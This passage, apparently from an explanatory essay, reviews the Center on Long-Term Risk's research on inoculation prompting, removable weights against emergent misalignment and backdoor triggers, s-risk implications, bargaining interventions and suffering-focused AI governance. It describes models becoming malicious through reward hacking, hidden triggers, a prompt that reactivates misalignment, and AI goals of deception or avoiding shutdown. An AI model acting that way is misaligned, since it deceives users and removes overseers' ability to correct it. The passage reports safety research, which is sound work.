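The meaning of the instruction mattered. An instruction that mentioned writing code but didn't mention making mistakes had no protective effect, although its wording was very close to one that worked. The method could also protect against a secret trigger that the researchers had not identified, as long as the instruction said that the assistant turned evil when it saw an unusual token.

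Inoculation seems to hide some traits without removing them. Several later instructions could still make the models broadly misaligned. One was "You write insecure code", which the researchers had not used in training and which doesn't ask for malice. A user might therefore bring back the behaviour by accident.

In follow-up work, the Center found that part of the apparent benefit can come from using the same instruction in every example. Models may learn to show a trait only when they see that instruction, whatever it says. Varying the wording helped models keep the desired traits, but it also brought back some of the unwanted ones.

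The Center has since tried using a small, removable set of model weights instead of an instruction. Researchers first train these weights to produce the unwanted trait, then attach them while the model learns its task, and discard them afterwards. Across nine experimental setups, this gave a better balance between keeping good traits and suppressing bad ones, but the size of the improvement was uncertain.

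### What the experiments imply about s-risks

The experiments show that malicious behaviour can appear as a side effect of training that has nothing to do with cruelty. This weakens the case for dismissing agential s-risks on the grounds that nobody would deliberately build a cruel AI. Reward hacking is an especially worrying cause of such behaviour because developers often reward it without noticing.

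They are still far from showing that a powerful AI would cause astronomical suffering. Most of the evidence comes from models' answers to questions, and the models don't behave consistently. Many misaligned answers are about power or deception. An AI with the goal of enslaving people might cause a great deal of suffering, but one whose goal was merely to avoid shutdown might cause none.

Research on spite would be more directly relevant. The Center has studied whether training models on zero-sum games makes them spiteful elsewhere, but as of December 2025 it had not published the results. In mid-2026 it decided to narrow its experiments to malevolent personas. This focus is closer to the Center's purpose than methods like inoculation prompting, which are useful for almost any kind of alignment.

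The Center also admits that its focus on personas may be wrong. Its paper *A Case for Model Persona Research* (2025) says that powerful AI might have traits unlike any human's, or that strong training pressure might produce certain traits whatever persona the AI began with. The Center's researchers think the persona explanation fits training models to follow instructions better than it fits reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This is a significant weakness, because much of AI's recent progress has come from reinforcement learning.

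### How forecasts affect the programme

The Center calls its work on personas a bet that the first powerful AI systems will resemble today's. Short timelines probably make that bet more likely to be right, though the Center doesn't say the bet depends on them. If AI research is automated in 2027, the systems involved will almost certainly be language models. But lessons about personas may not apply to superintelligence if Byrnes is right that it will come from a more brain-like design.

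Short timelines are also a reason to prioritise the Center's ties with AI companies over new theory about bargaining. The theory would take longer to have any effect, unless AI systems can soon do most of the research.

The importance of SPIs depends more on how many powerful AI systems there are. If one system gains control of everything, it has no rivals left to bargain with. A slow takeoff makes several powerful systems more likely, and so does an agreement that keeps the United States and China close together.

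An example with invented numbers shows how these probabilities combine. Suppose there is a 50% chance of several powerful systems, a 10% chance that they would have a catastrophic conflict without SPIs, and an 80% chance that they would use SPIs and avoid it. The risk of catastrophic conflict is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1%. If the Center's work raised the chance of using SPIs to 85%, the risk would fall to 0.75%. If the chance of several powerful systems were 90%, the same work would reduce the risk from 1.8% to 1.35%, almost twice the reduction.

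### Strategic readiness

The Center also studies when to use its interventions, which it calls strategic readiness, because they could backfire. Researchers ask under what conditions an intervention would reliably reduce s-risks, how it could make things worse, and what developments would show that it was time to act.

To answer these questions, the Center on Long-Term Risk planned to use scenarios and "nearcasting", or working out how its interventions would perform if powerful AI arrived soon and in a form similar to today's. For surrogate goals, the most important condition may be that an AI hasn't yet made other bargaining commitments. An intervention that looks good on average could still fail the test if a small change in circumstances would make it harmful.

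It is hard to judge how well this works, because the Center has kept much of the research private. It has published a memo on what makes an intervention robust, and in December 2025 it hoped to hire one researcher to continue the work. Its summer 2026 update describes only two research streams, SPIs and personas, though one summer fellow was working on broader s-risk strategy.

Short timelines leave less time to find every way an intervention could backfire. This may be another reason to start with modest requests, such as asking companies not to rule out SPIs.

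### Suffering-focused AI governance

In 2026, other people concerned about suffering proposed a much broader approach called suffering-focused AI governance. They want researchers to ask how laws, institutions and norms for AI could most effectively reduce suffering. The approach would cover animal welfare, public health, war, the concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems.

They would choose between these problems by asking where AI could affect suffering most, which problems people can solve, and which receive too little attention. They would also examine policies that others support for different reasons. For example, a rule designed to prevent cyberattacks or economic disruption might also reduce suffering, either as it stands or with a small change.

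This approach could also address incidental s-risks, in which suffering is a by-product. The Center's two streams mostly leave these out. Improving how AI systems bargain with each other or removing their malicious traits wouldn't protect digital workers whose owners didn't care about them. Laws about how people may treat animals and digital minds might help more.

However, a field that covers everything from hospitals to digital minds could divide a small number of researchers among too many topics, and much of the suffering it covers would be far smaller in scale than an s-risk. The proposal also consists mainly of questions and a way to rank them, whereas the Center already has training methods that an AI company could test.
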